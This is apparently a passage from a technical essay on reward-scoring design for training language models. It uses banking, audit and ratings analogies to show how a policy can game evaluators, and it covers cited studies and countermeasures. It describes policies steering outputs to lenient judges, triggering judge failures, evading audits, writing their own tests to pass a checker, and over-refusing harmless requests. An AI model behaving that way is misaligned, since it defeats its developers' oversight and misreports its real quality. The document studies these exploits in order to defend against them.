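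After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators tried to stop banks from escaping bad ratings by switching regulators. Their coordinating council, FFIEC (2009), told the agencies not to consider a bank's request to switch while serious enforcement action was pending, and expected existing ratings to stay in place after a switch. The FDIC's archive now marks its copy of this statement as inactive, but Congress included a related restriction in section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010.

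The *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, explains that a bank generally can't switch between state and national charters while it is under a formal enforcement order. For an exception, the new federal regulator must submit a plan for fixing the problem, and the old regulator has 30 days to object. If the switch goes ahead, the new regulator keeps the old ratings and corrective measures in place. The agencies expected exceptions to be rare.

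The restriction doesn't apply to most switches. Kline (2026) reports in *Why some California-licensed banks may seek federal charters* that industry observers think higher fees and fear of a tougher new state regulator may push some banks towards federal supervision. State examiners were more lenient in the earlier study, so a developer shouldn't assume the same evaluator will always be the lenient one. Exceptions can also be controversial. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter* that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned a decision to let a bank switch while it was under an order about its money-laundering controls.

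A training system could use a similar rule when an output moves from one evaluator to another. The first verdict would stand unless the second evaluator identified a specific mistake in it. A fallback judge could then overturn a rejection of "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours", but not on a general impression that the answer looked good. The rule wouldn't stop a judge from inventing a mistake, much as the verifier invented a reason to accept the opening bracket.

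### Calibrating evaluators on the same outputs

The gap between evaluators is easier to reduce when training a model than in banking, because every evaluator can score the same outputs. The developer can then see where the evaluators disagree and revise the instructions or retrain whichever evaluator is wrong. Evidence on the training of bank examiners offers some support for this approach, but it is a correlation across states, so it can't show that the training narrowed the gap.

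It is tempting to subtract each judge's average instead, but this can create a new incentive. In the earlier two-judge example, the lenient judge's average is 0.125 higher, entirely because it passes more wrong answers. Subtracting 0.125 from all its scores gives:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.175 |

The averages now match, but a wrong answer still scores 0.125 higher with the lenient judge, and a right answer now scores 0.125 higher with the strict one. If the policy learned to sort its answers this way, its average reward would rise from 0.50 to 0.5625 without any improvement in the work. This gain of 0.0625 is smaller than the 0.10 available before the correction, but it still rewards steering.

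The correction does much more harm if the developer calculates each judge's average from the outputs the router sent to that judge. After steering, those averages were 0.408 for the lenient judge and 0.95 for the strict one, so the lenient judge would look severe. Equalising the averages would raise its scores by 0.54 relative to the strict judge's, and the policy would get even higher scores by sending it bad work.

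The developer should therefore calibrate only on a shared sample, and recalibrate on new outputs as the policy changes. The bank figures from 1996 to 2010 may also not describe the gap in future ratings, because the OCC's *2026 bulletins* include a proposal to revise the rating system.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

Calibration won't last if evaluators gain by being lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. Among other safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

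These safeguards didn't work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably skipping measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for one air pollutant, soot and other suspended particles, but independent engineers who measured the same plants found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the independent measurements.

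The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
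- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on bringing in more honest firms.

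Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, perhaps because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants that were only slightly over, so more honest reports gave those plants little reason to pollute less.

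The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would do little alone. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would be a weak incentive if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

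The bonus for accuracy began a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. When it started, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results could fade over a longer period, for example if auditors began to collude with the engineers who checked them.

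### Paying evaluators for accuracy in training

A policy doesn't choose its evaluator, but a router can still favor evaluators that suit the policy. LASER gives more work to reward models whose preferences the policy learns easily, as measured by its training loss. A developer could instead follow the Gujarat audit reform by having a trusted evaluator recheck a random sample of each reward model's judgments, then updating the router according to how often the two matched.

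Staff can have a conflict of interest too. If managers assess a training team by its reward curves, the team has a reason to choose a generous judge. Another team could choose the judges and run the back-checks.

Back-checks can also act directly on the policy's reward. Suppose a pass earns 1, the system back-checks a random share c of passes, and a false pass costs the policy P instead. If the back-check never errs, a wrong answer that gets past the first judge is worth

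(1 − c) − cP

on average. With 20% back-checks, this is zero when P is 4, so a wrong answer gains nothing by reaching the lenient judge. If the back-check simply corrected the score to zero, a false pass would still be worth 0.8. As with partial random assignment, that leaves most of the incentive in place.

How well a large penalty works depends heavily on the accuracy of the back-check. If the back-check missed half of the false passes, a false pass would still be worth 0.5 on average with P at 4. If it wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers, the average value of a correct pass would fall only from 1 to 0.95, but a few correct answers would score −4, and one such score could dominate the update for its group. The developer should start with a smaller penalty and more frequent checks unless the trusted evaluator is very accurate.

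### Credit ratings and the reform that didn't happen

Companies and banks that sell bonds usually pay an agency to rate the bonds. In ratings shopping, the seller asks several agencies for an opinion and uses the most favourable one. This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, because the seller keeps the errors that help and discards the rest. Keeping the better of two verdicts has the same effect as a fallback, which in the earlier example passed more wrong answers than the lenient judge did alone.

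Rating agencies may also bias their ratings to win business. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied securities built from bundles of debt and found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the team that dealt with new business.

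In 2008 the largest rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work in advance, so that an agency would get paid even if the seller chose another one. In 2010 the US Senate went further and voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured security. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but did not create the board. Opponents had argued that guaranteed work would weaken the incentive to produce better ratings, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement.

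The first objection also applies to training. If every judge receives a fixed share of outputs regardless of quality, better judges have no advantage. The Gujarat reform addressed this by paying auditors more for accuracy, which requires someone to re-check their work. An engineer could re-measure a factory's chimney within days, but a bond's quality may take years to become clear. Assigning judges is therefore easiest to defend for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where someone can quickly check the verdict.

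More recently, concern has shifted to private ratings, which agencies show only to selected investors. American insurers hold many bonds with such ratings, and a better rating reduces the capital they must set aside. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, chairman of the bank UBS, compared insurers' use of small agencies to the ratings shopping that preceded the 2008 crisis. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets standards for state regulators, had already adopted a procedure in 2024 that lets its own analysts challenge ratings they consider unreasonable, planned to start in 2026. The procedure does not restrict the choice of agency, but it adds something like a back-check.

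### Making repeat attempts visible

A random draw also loses much of its value if a party can reject the result. In April 2022, two groups of lawyers challenged in federal court an Alabama law that banned puberty blockers and hormones for transgender minors. Both groups withdrew their cases after the cases reached Judge Liles Burke, and one soon filed a new case with different plaintiffs. A three-judge panel concluded in 2023 that eleven lawyers had tried to get around the court's assignment of judges, and Burke sanctioned three of them in 2025.

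Federal procedure generally lets plaintiffs withdraw a case without permission before the defendant responds, so much of the dispute was about the lawyers' motives. The attempt also failed, because the new case came to Burke as well. He temporarily blocked the ban on these medicines. A rule that sends every refiled case back to its first judge would be simpler, because nobody would have to prove why the plaintiff withdrew. But the rule must also cover cases refiled with different plaintiffs.

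The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices deals with repeat attempts by requiring disclosure. Many devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess them. The manufacturer can choose which body to use, but can't apply to two at once for the same assessment. When it applies, it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. The manufacturer can still look for a lenient body, but that body will know about the earlier attempt.

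As a routine fix, a training system may send an answer to a backup judge when the first judge times out on a long answer or returns a verdict that the program can't read. If the backup is more lenient, the policy can learn to write answers that make the first judge fail. The retry then acts as a router, although nobody designed it as one and the log might not show it as one.

Suppose the strict judge gets 80% of draws and the lenient judge 20%, and each always gives the same verdict on the same answer. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time on its first submission. If the system draws a new judge after each rejection, allowing up to three submissions in all, the chance of passing rises to about 19%. If the first judge handles every resubmission, the chance stays at 10%.

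Keeping the same judge helps much less when the policy can submit a different answer each time, because the number of attempts then matters more than the choice of judge. If three wrong answers have independent chances of passing and the policy keeps the best score, at least one passes about 27% of the time when a new judge is drawn for each attempt and 25% when the judge is fixed. The system should give the policy the average score of all its submissions, which brings the expected reward back to 0.10, or subtract a penalty for each extra submission.

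The system should also move the whole group of outputs to the backup judge when the first judge fails on one of them. All the outputs are then judged with the same severity, so the one that caused the failure gains no advantage over the others.

These rules can discourage useful revision. A programmer who runs the tests, finds a bug and fixes it does better work than one who submits the first draft, and a policy should be able to do the same. The developer can allow this by counting only submissions for a score, not drafts or test runs. But if the policy can run the same tests that determine its reward, each run is effectively another submission.

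### Giving every output a score

The Gujarat audits also suggest that an effect can be harder to detect when the worst performers avoid evaluation. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in the first year, although the regulator could close a plant for this. Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants in the old system. When they looked only at plants that had submitted audits, the effect on pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They found the full effect because they also measured pollution at the plants that hadn't.

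A developer should decide before training how to score every possible output, including invalid or incomplete ones and those in which the model declines to answer. If any kind of output goes unscored, the policy can produce it to avoid a bad score, as Composer did with broken tool calls. Counting all of these outputs as failures prevents this, but it can also teach the policy to guess rather than decline.

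Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L, and "I don't know" earns a. If the policy's chance of being right is p, answering pays more than declining when

p > (a + L) / (1 + L)

With L at 1 and a at 0, the policy should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. At a = −0.5, it should answer whenever its chance is above 25%. At a = −1, declining is as bad as being wrong, so even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. If a is too high, the policy declines questions it could have answered. At a = 0.5, for example, it should decline unless it is at least 75% likely to be right.

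The developer can therefore set the score from the level of confidence that users need. A medical question may need a higher threshold than a crossword clue. The score should depend on the prompt, because a policy that could choose its own category could choose the one with the easier threshold.

Clarifying questions need a different rule, because a good question can improve the final answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a request has two equally likely readings. A policy that answers immediately succeeds half the time, for an average reward of 0. Asking first raises its success rate to 90% and its average reward to 0.8. Subtracting a 0.1 penalty for bothering the user leaves 0.7, so asking is still better. On a clear request, the policy would succeed 90% of the time without asking, so the question would only reduce its average reward from 0.8 to 0.7.

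Allowing clarifying questions works only if the system waits for the user's reply and scores the completed task. If it immediately scores the question as a failure, the policy learns to guess what the user meant. If it leaves the question unscored, the policy may ask one whenever a task looks difficult.

Refusals raise a more serious version of the same problem. If the evaluator scores every refusal as a failure to help, training will discourage the policy from refusing dangerous requests. If a refusal sends the output to a separate safety judge that nearly always approves, the policy can learn to refuse difficult but harmless requests. The developer can avoid both problems by deciding from the prompt whether a refusal is appropriate and using the same evaluator for refusals and answers. Some requests are ambiguous, so people should regularly check a sample of refusals and answers.

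When the evaluator fails to score an output and no backup is available, the developer can drop the whole group of outputs and record the reason. If the developer dropped only the output that caused the failure, that output would avoid being scored while the others would not. If such failures become more common during training, the policy may have learned to cause them.

| Countermeasure | Path it closes | Evidence | Side effect |
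|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate evaluators on shared outputs | Gaining from a more lenient evaluator | The bank study measured the gap, but did not test calibration | Matching only the averages can reward sending good work to the strict evaluator |
| Keep the first verdict unless the next evaluator finds a specific mistake | Changing evaluator to escape a bad verdict | Banks' ratings improved after they switched charters; the effect of the later limits is unclear | Some of the first evaluator's mistakes will stand |
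| Assign and pay evaluators independently, with back-checks | Gaining work by being lenient | False reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat under the full package | Back-checks cost money, and large penalties magnify their errors |
| Keep the same evaluator and count every submission | Trying again until a favourable verdict arrives | Courts and the EU have rules against it, but their effect is unmeasured | The policy may revise its work less |
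| Give every output a defined score | Avoiding evaluation | Cursor reported a fix for broken tool calls, without a comparison run | A harsh score encourages guessing and discourages justified questions and refusals |

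## Choosing a scoring design on a limited budget

If one strong judge scores every output, the policy has no router to steer, but the developer may not be able to afford that judge. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that assess computer-using models, Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the hard cases and cost about $100 to run once on the whole test. The best judge costing less than $3 was right on 57.0% of the hard cases. Over the whole test, cutting the price by a factor of 42 lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. Average accuracy therefore understates the strong judge's advantage on hard cases, where steering is likely to appear first.

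Price is only a rough guide to quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared several judges' grading of medical answers with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-5 wrongly gave credit on 4.4% of the criteria and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on 5.0%. GPT-4o-mini did so on 10.3%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 37.1%.

The table compares five designs, assuming that a cheap evaluator costs 1 per output and a strong judge costs 20.

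| Design | Average cost | Accuracy | Openness to steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong judge for everything | 20 | That of the strong judge | None |
| Routing by prompt, with 20% going to the strong judge | 4.8 | High if the prompt shows which outputs need the strong judge | None within a single response |
| Escalating the most uncertain 15% | 4.0 | Usually better than making the same number of strong calls at random | Open, because the output affects the uncertainty |
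| Random assignment, with 20% going to the strong judge | 4.8 | The weighted average of the two | None |
| A panel of both, with averaged scores | 21 | Often no better than its best member | None, unless the panel drops disagreements |

Under all five, the policy can still exploit the evaluators' own mistakes.

Wu and Lu compared several of these designs using four small reward models. On AlpacaEval 2, BayesianRouter scored 63.2, the best single reward model scored 61.9, and a majority vote of all four scored 60.8. LASER and random assignment scored lower than the vote. BayesianRouter, the highest-scoring design, was also the most open to steering. The vote did worse than the best single model even though it needed four calls per comparison instead of one.

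### Escalating uncertain comparisons

Xu and colleagues tested escalation with a cheap reward model that compares two responses to the same prompt. They built it from Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 6,766 human-judged pairs. It outputs a single number, the estimated difference in quality between the responses.

They used comparisons because human preferences reveal only differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged, so two reward models could give very different scores and both fit the data. A disagreement between their scores wouldn't necessarily mean that either was uncertain.

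To estimate uncertainty, they used a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), which measures how far a pair lies from the training data. The network turns each pair into a list of numbers, φ. After training, one more pass over the data computes a matrix Σ, which records how well the training pairs covered each direction of φ. The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where λ is a constant. For a familiar pair, u is close to 1, and it grows as pairs become less familiar.

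Two equally good responses get an estimated difference near zero even if the pair is familiar, and a strong judge may not be able to separate them either. Xu and colleagues therefore use only u, not the estimated difference, to decide which pairs go to the strong judge. When u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses and picks a winner or declares a tie. The system converts a win into a large fixed difference and a tie into zero.

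A response's advantage is its average difference from the other responses in its group. With four responses per prompt, each response is in three comparisons. The reward model may decide some of these and DeepSeek-R1 the rest.

Xu and colleagues compared this router with one that sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random:

| Test | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
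|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%.

The uncertainty router took more time than random routing for the same number of calls, because uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer. Sending it 24.1% of RewardBench pairs took 540 seconds with the uncertainty router and 361 seconds with random calls. Even so, the uncertainty router reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random calls needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

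The advantage in training was smaller. With about 18% of comparisons going to DeepSeek-R1, the policy trained with the uncertainty router won 29.8% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, and the one trained with random calls won 28.5%. The policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1%. But two other runs with random calls scored 26.5% and 27.7%, below the reward model alone. Occasional help from a better judge shouldn't make a policy worse, so differences of a point or so may well be noise.

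Other tests suggest that escalation works best when the cheap evaluator is already fairly good. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) paired a compressed 0.6-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one. Escalating 25% of decisions recovered 84% of the accuracy gap between them and saved about half the computation, but the gap was less than two points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cheap judge that did little better than chance, so the router had to escalate 92% to 100% of items.

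### When the cheap scorer is confidently wrong

An uncertainty router can't catch mistakes that the cheap scorer makes with confidence. Because u only measures how unfamiliar an answer is, it can be low for a wrong answer that looks much like the good answers in the training data. Such mistakes were common in Xu and colleagues' tests. Even with 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs going to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the hard part was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair.

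In training, the policy could learn to produce more of these mistakes. Suppose the lenient judge from the earlier example is the cheap scorer and the strict judge is the strong one. If the router escalates 60% of wrong answers in an unusual style but only 5% of those in a familiar style, 15% of the unusual ones and about 29% of the familiar ones will pass. Training would favour the familiar style because its wrong answers reach the strong judge less often. The effect should be weaker in Xu and colleagues' design, where one evaluator judges both responses in a pair. Their comparison with random calls doesn't test for this effect, because the benchmark responses are fixed and the training results measure only the finished policy's quality.

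Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of avoidance in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a small policy with a small reward model and had stronger reward models check any output that the small one scored much higher than a second small reward model did. If the policy learned to avoid the checks, outputs should pile up just below the threshold for a check. The excess there was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% in runs with random checks, but the uncertainty interval for the difference just included zero, so this evidence is only preliminary. Overall, the two small reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, and the share of outputs checked rose from 5% to 8.2%. A developer using escalation should budget for a similar rise.

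### Combining several judges

A panel avoids the routing problem by having every judge score every output, but adding judges doesn't always improve training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much the choice of a single judge matters. They trained the same four-billion-parameter model separately with each of five judges, using the same marking criteria. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained versions ranged from 0.296, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge, to 0.339, with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also marked the test, which could have favoured the version trained with it, but the ranking was similar when an unrelated model marked the answers.

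They then averaged the ratings from two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.1. This gave a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from using each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the trainer ignored the roughly 5% of outputs on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale.

The best version also gave more weight to confident ratings. Each judge assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues used those probabilities to compute the mean and variance of the judge's rating, then weighted the mean by 1/(1 + variance). For DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, this weighting alone gave 0.330, slightly worse than either judge by itself. Combining it with the rule for dropping disagreements gave 0.364.

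These gains may not be reliable. On a smaller set of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would give a lower score than dropping nothing or 5%, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

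Dropping outputs the judges disagree on also lets the policy avoid bad scores. The trainer replaces a dropped output's reward with the group average, so its advantage is zero. A wrong answer that only one judge accepts then avoids the negative advantage it might otherwise get. Such answers don't become more common on average, but they make up a growing share of the wrong answers as training suppresses the rest. Liu and colleagues add that the rule can discard an output when only one judge has detected a real safety problem. A developer who uses this rule should track how many outputs it drops and have a stronger judge check a sample.

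### Why shared errors survive a panel

Suppose judge k gives an output the score q + b + eₖ, where q is the output's true quality, b is the error all the judges share, and eₖ is the judge's own error. If the judges' own errors are independent, averaging the scores of n judges shrinks that part of the error in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging doesn't reduce b, so the policy can still raise its score by writing outputs for which b is large. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal b either.

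In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but training still collapsed late on, with the panel's reward rising while the policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) had already found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduce exploitation but don't end it. Groups worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

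Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one company. Between a leading model and a smaller open one, it was 0.07. Adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, but the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% when only GPT, Claude and Grok voted.

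Kohli found that the best single judge clearly beat a nine-judge panel on two of three datasets and practically tied with it on the third. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. A different kind of evidence may help more than another vote. *JuryProbe* (2026), for example, checks a panel's riskier acceptances of factual claims against source material.

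### Adding random checks to escalation

A developer can make escalation harder to steer by also sending the strong judge some of the cases the cheap scorer is confident about. Suppose the cheap scorer costs 1 per output and scores everything, while the strong judge costs 20 per output and scores the most uncertain 15% plus a random 5% of the rest. The strong judge then scores 15% + 4.25% = 19.25% of outputs, so the average cost per output is 1 + 20 × 0.1925 = 4.85, compared with 20 for using the strong judge alone. The random checks account for only 0.85 of this. If the uncertain share doubled to 30% during training, the average cost would rise to 7.70.

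The random checks also provide information that the cheap scorer can't. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two hypothetical cases. In one, every answer that a verifier accepts is right. In the other, some of those answers are wrong, but the verifier gives the same verdicts. Training would produce the same scores and updates in both cases, so no monitor with only these records could distinguish them.

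Both evaluators score the outputs that get a random check, so those scores can serve as shadow scores. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, about 425 would get a random check, enough to estimate a false-acceptance rate of 5% to within about two percentage points.

### How large the penalty must be

The earlier back-check calculation also gives the smallest penalty that makes steering toward a confident false acceptance pointless. If an ordinary failure earns 0 and an audit with probability p replaces a false acceptance's reward of 1 with −F, steering stops paying when

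F ≥ (1 − p)/p.

At this minimum penalty, the standard deviation of the reward for a false acceptance is √F. For the mixed design, this gives:

| Random checks on confident outputs | Average cost | Minimum penalty F | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.85 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 5.70 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 7.40 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 12.50 | 1 | 1.0 |

Rare audits cost less but make training noisy. With a 5% audit rate, about two-thirds of groups containing eight false acceptances get no audit. If exactly one output is audited, the group's average reward falls to −1.5, which gives that output an advantage of −17.5 and the other seven +2.5 each. The update then reinforces seven answers that are just as bad as the one that was caught. The policy learns to avoid false acceptances only from comparisons with honest answers, over many groups.

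The strong judge's mistakes also do more harm when audits are rare. If it audits 5% of outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers it sees, one correct answer in 400 scores −19. Consistent mistakes are worse, because a correct method that the strong judge always rejects earns nothing on average, the same as a false acceptance. And if the strong judge misses half of all false acceptances, the minimum penalty at a 5% audit rate rises from 19 to 39.

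Wang and colleagues compared rare, severe audits with frequent, mild ones, keeping the audit rate times the penalty factor (p × F) at 1. When other models compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, the trained policy won 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with 2% audits and a penalty factor of 50, and 71.4% with 20% audits and a factor of 5. The most extreme negative advantage was −28.7 with the rare audits and −7.5 with the frequent ones. These figures don't transfer directly because the penalty grew with the size of the overestimate.

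The formula is unreliable if the trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In the group of eight, the caught output would then get −2.47 and the others +0.35, however large F is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and show its effect on programming problems. Their policy had learned to cheat by writing its own tests for the checker to run. In one set of four runs, they audited 40% of passes with a penalty equivalent to F = 4. The formula requires only F = 1.5, but the audits failed to suppress cheating in three of the runs.

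The order of the audits mattered more. In a group of 16 where only one answer passes, that answer gets an advantage of 3.75. If 12 pass, each gets only about 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passes first. With a budget of a third of all passes and a penalty equivalent to F = 1, these targeted audits nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps. Random audits with the same penalty and budget left cheating in 46% to 56% of outputs. Targeted audits also worked with a budget of 20%, but not with 10%.

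This targeting gives the policy's outputs another way to influence which evaluator judges them. The strong verifier checks groups with many passes last, and a policy that cheats on nearly every attempt produces such groups. Cheating did spread into those groups in runs where Li and colleagues scored cheats only as ordinary failures. A developer who targets audits this way should also keep some random audits.

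### A decision procedure

1. Measure the leniency gap on hard prompts, separately for right and wrong answers. If the cheap evaluator accepts few more wrong answers than the strong judge and is otherwise accurate enough, use it for everything. If it falls a little short, try improving it before adding a router. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found that averaging repeated scores and adding task-specific criteria gave better value than escalation.

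2. If the gap is large and the budget allows, use the strong judge for everything. A smaller run may make this possible. For the evaluation cost of the mixed design, the strong judge could score about 24% as many outputs.

3. If that is still too expensive, check whether the prompt shows which outputs need the strong judge. If it does, route by prompt. If the evaluators are about equally good but make different mistakes, draw one at random for each prompt. Use a panel only if it beats its best member on a trusted sample.

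4. If the router must read the output, use escalation with random checks. Make the checks as frequent as the budget allows before setting the penalty, and don't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. With a budget of 7.4 per output, for example, check 20% of the confident outputs and set F at 4 if the strong judge is reliable. If its errors make that penalty unsafe, or the steering gain keeps rising, return to step 2 and score fewer outputs with the strong judge.
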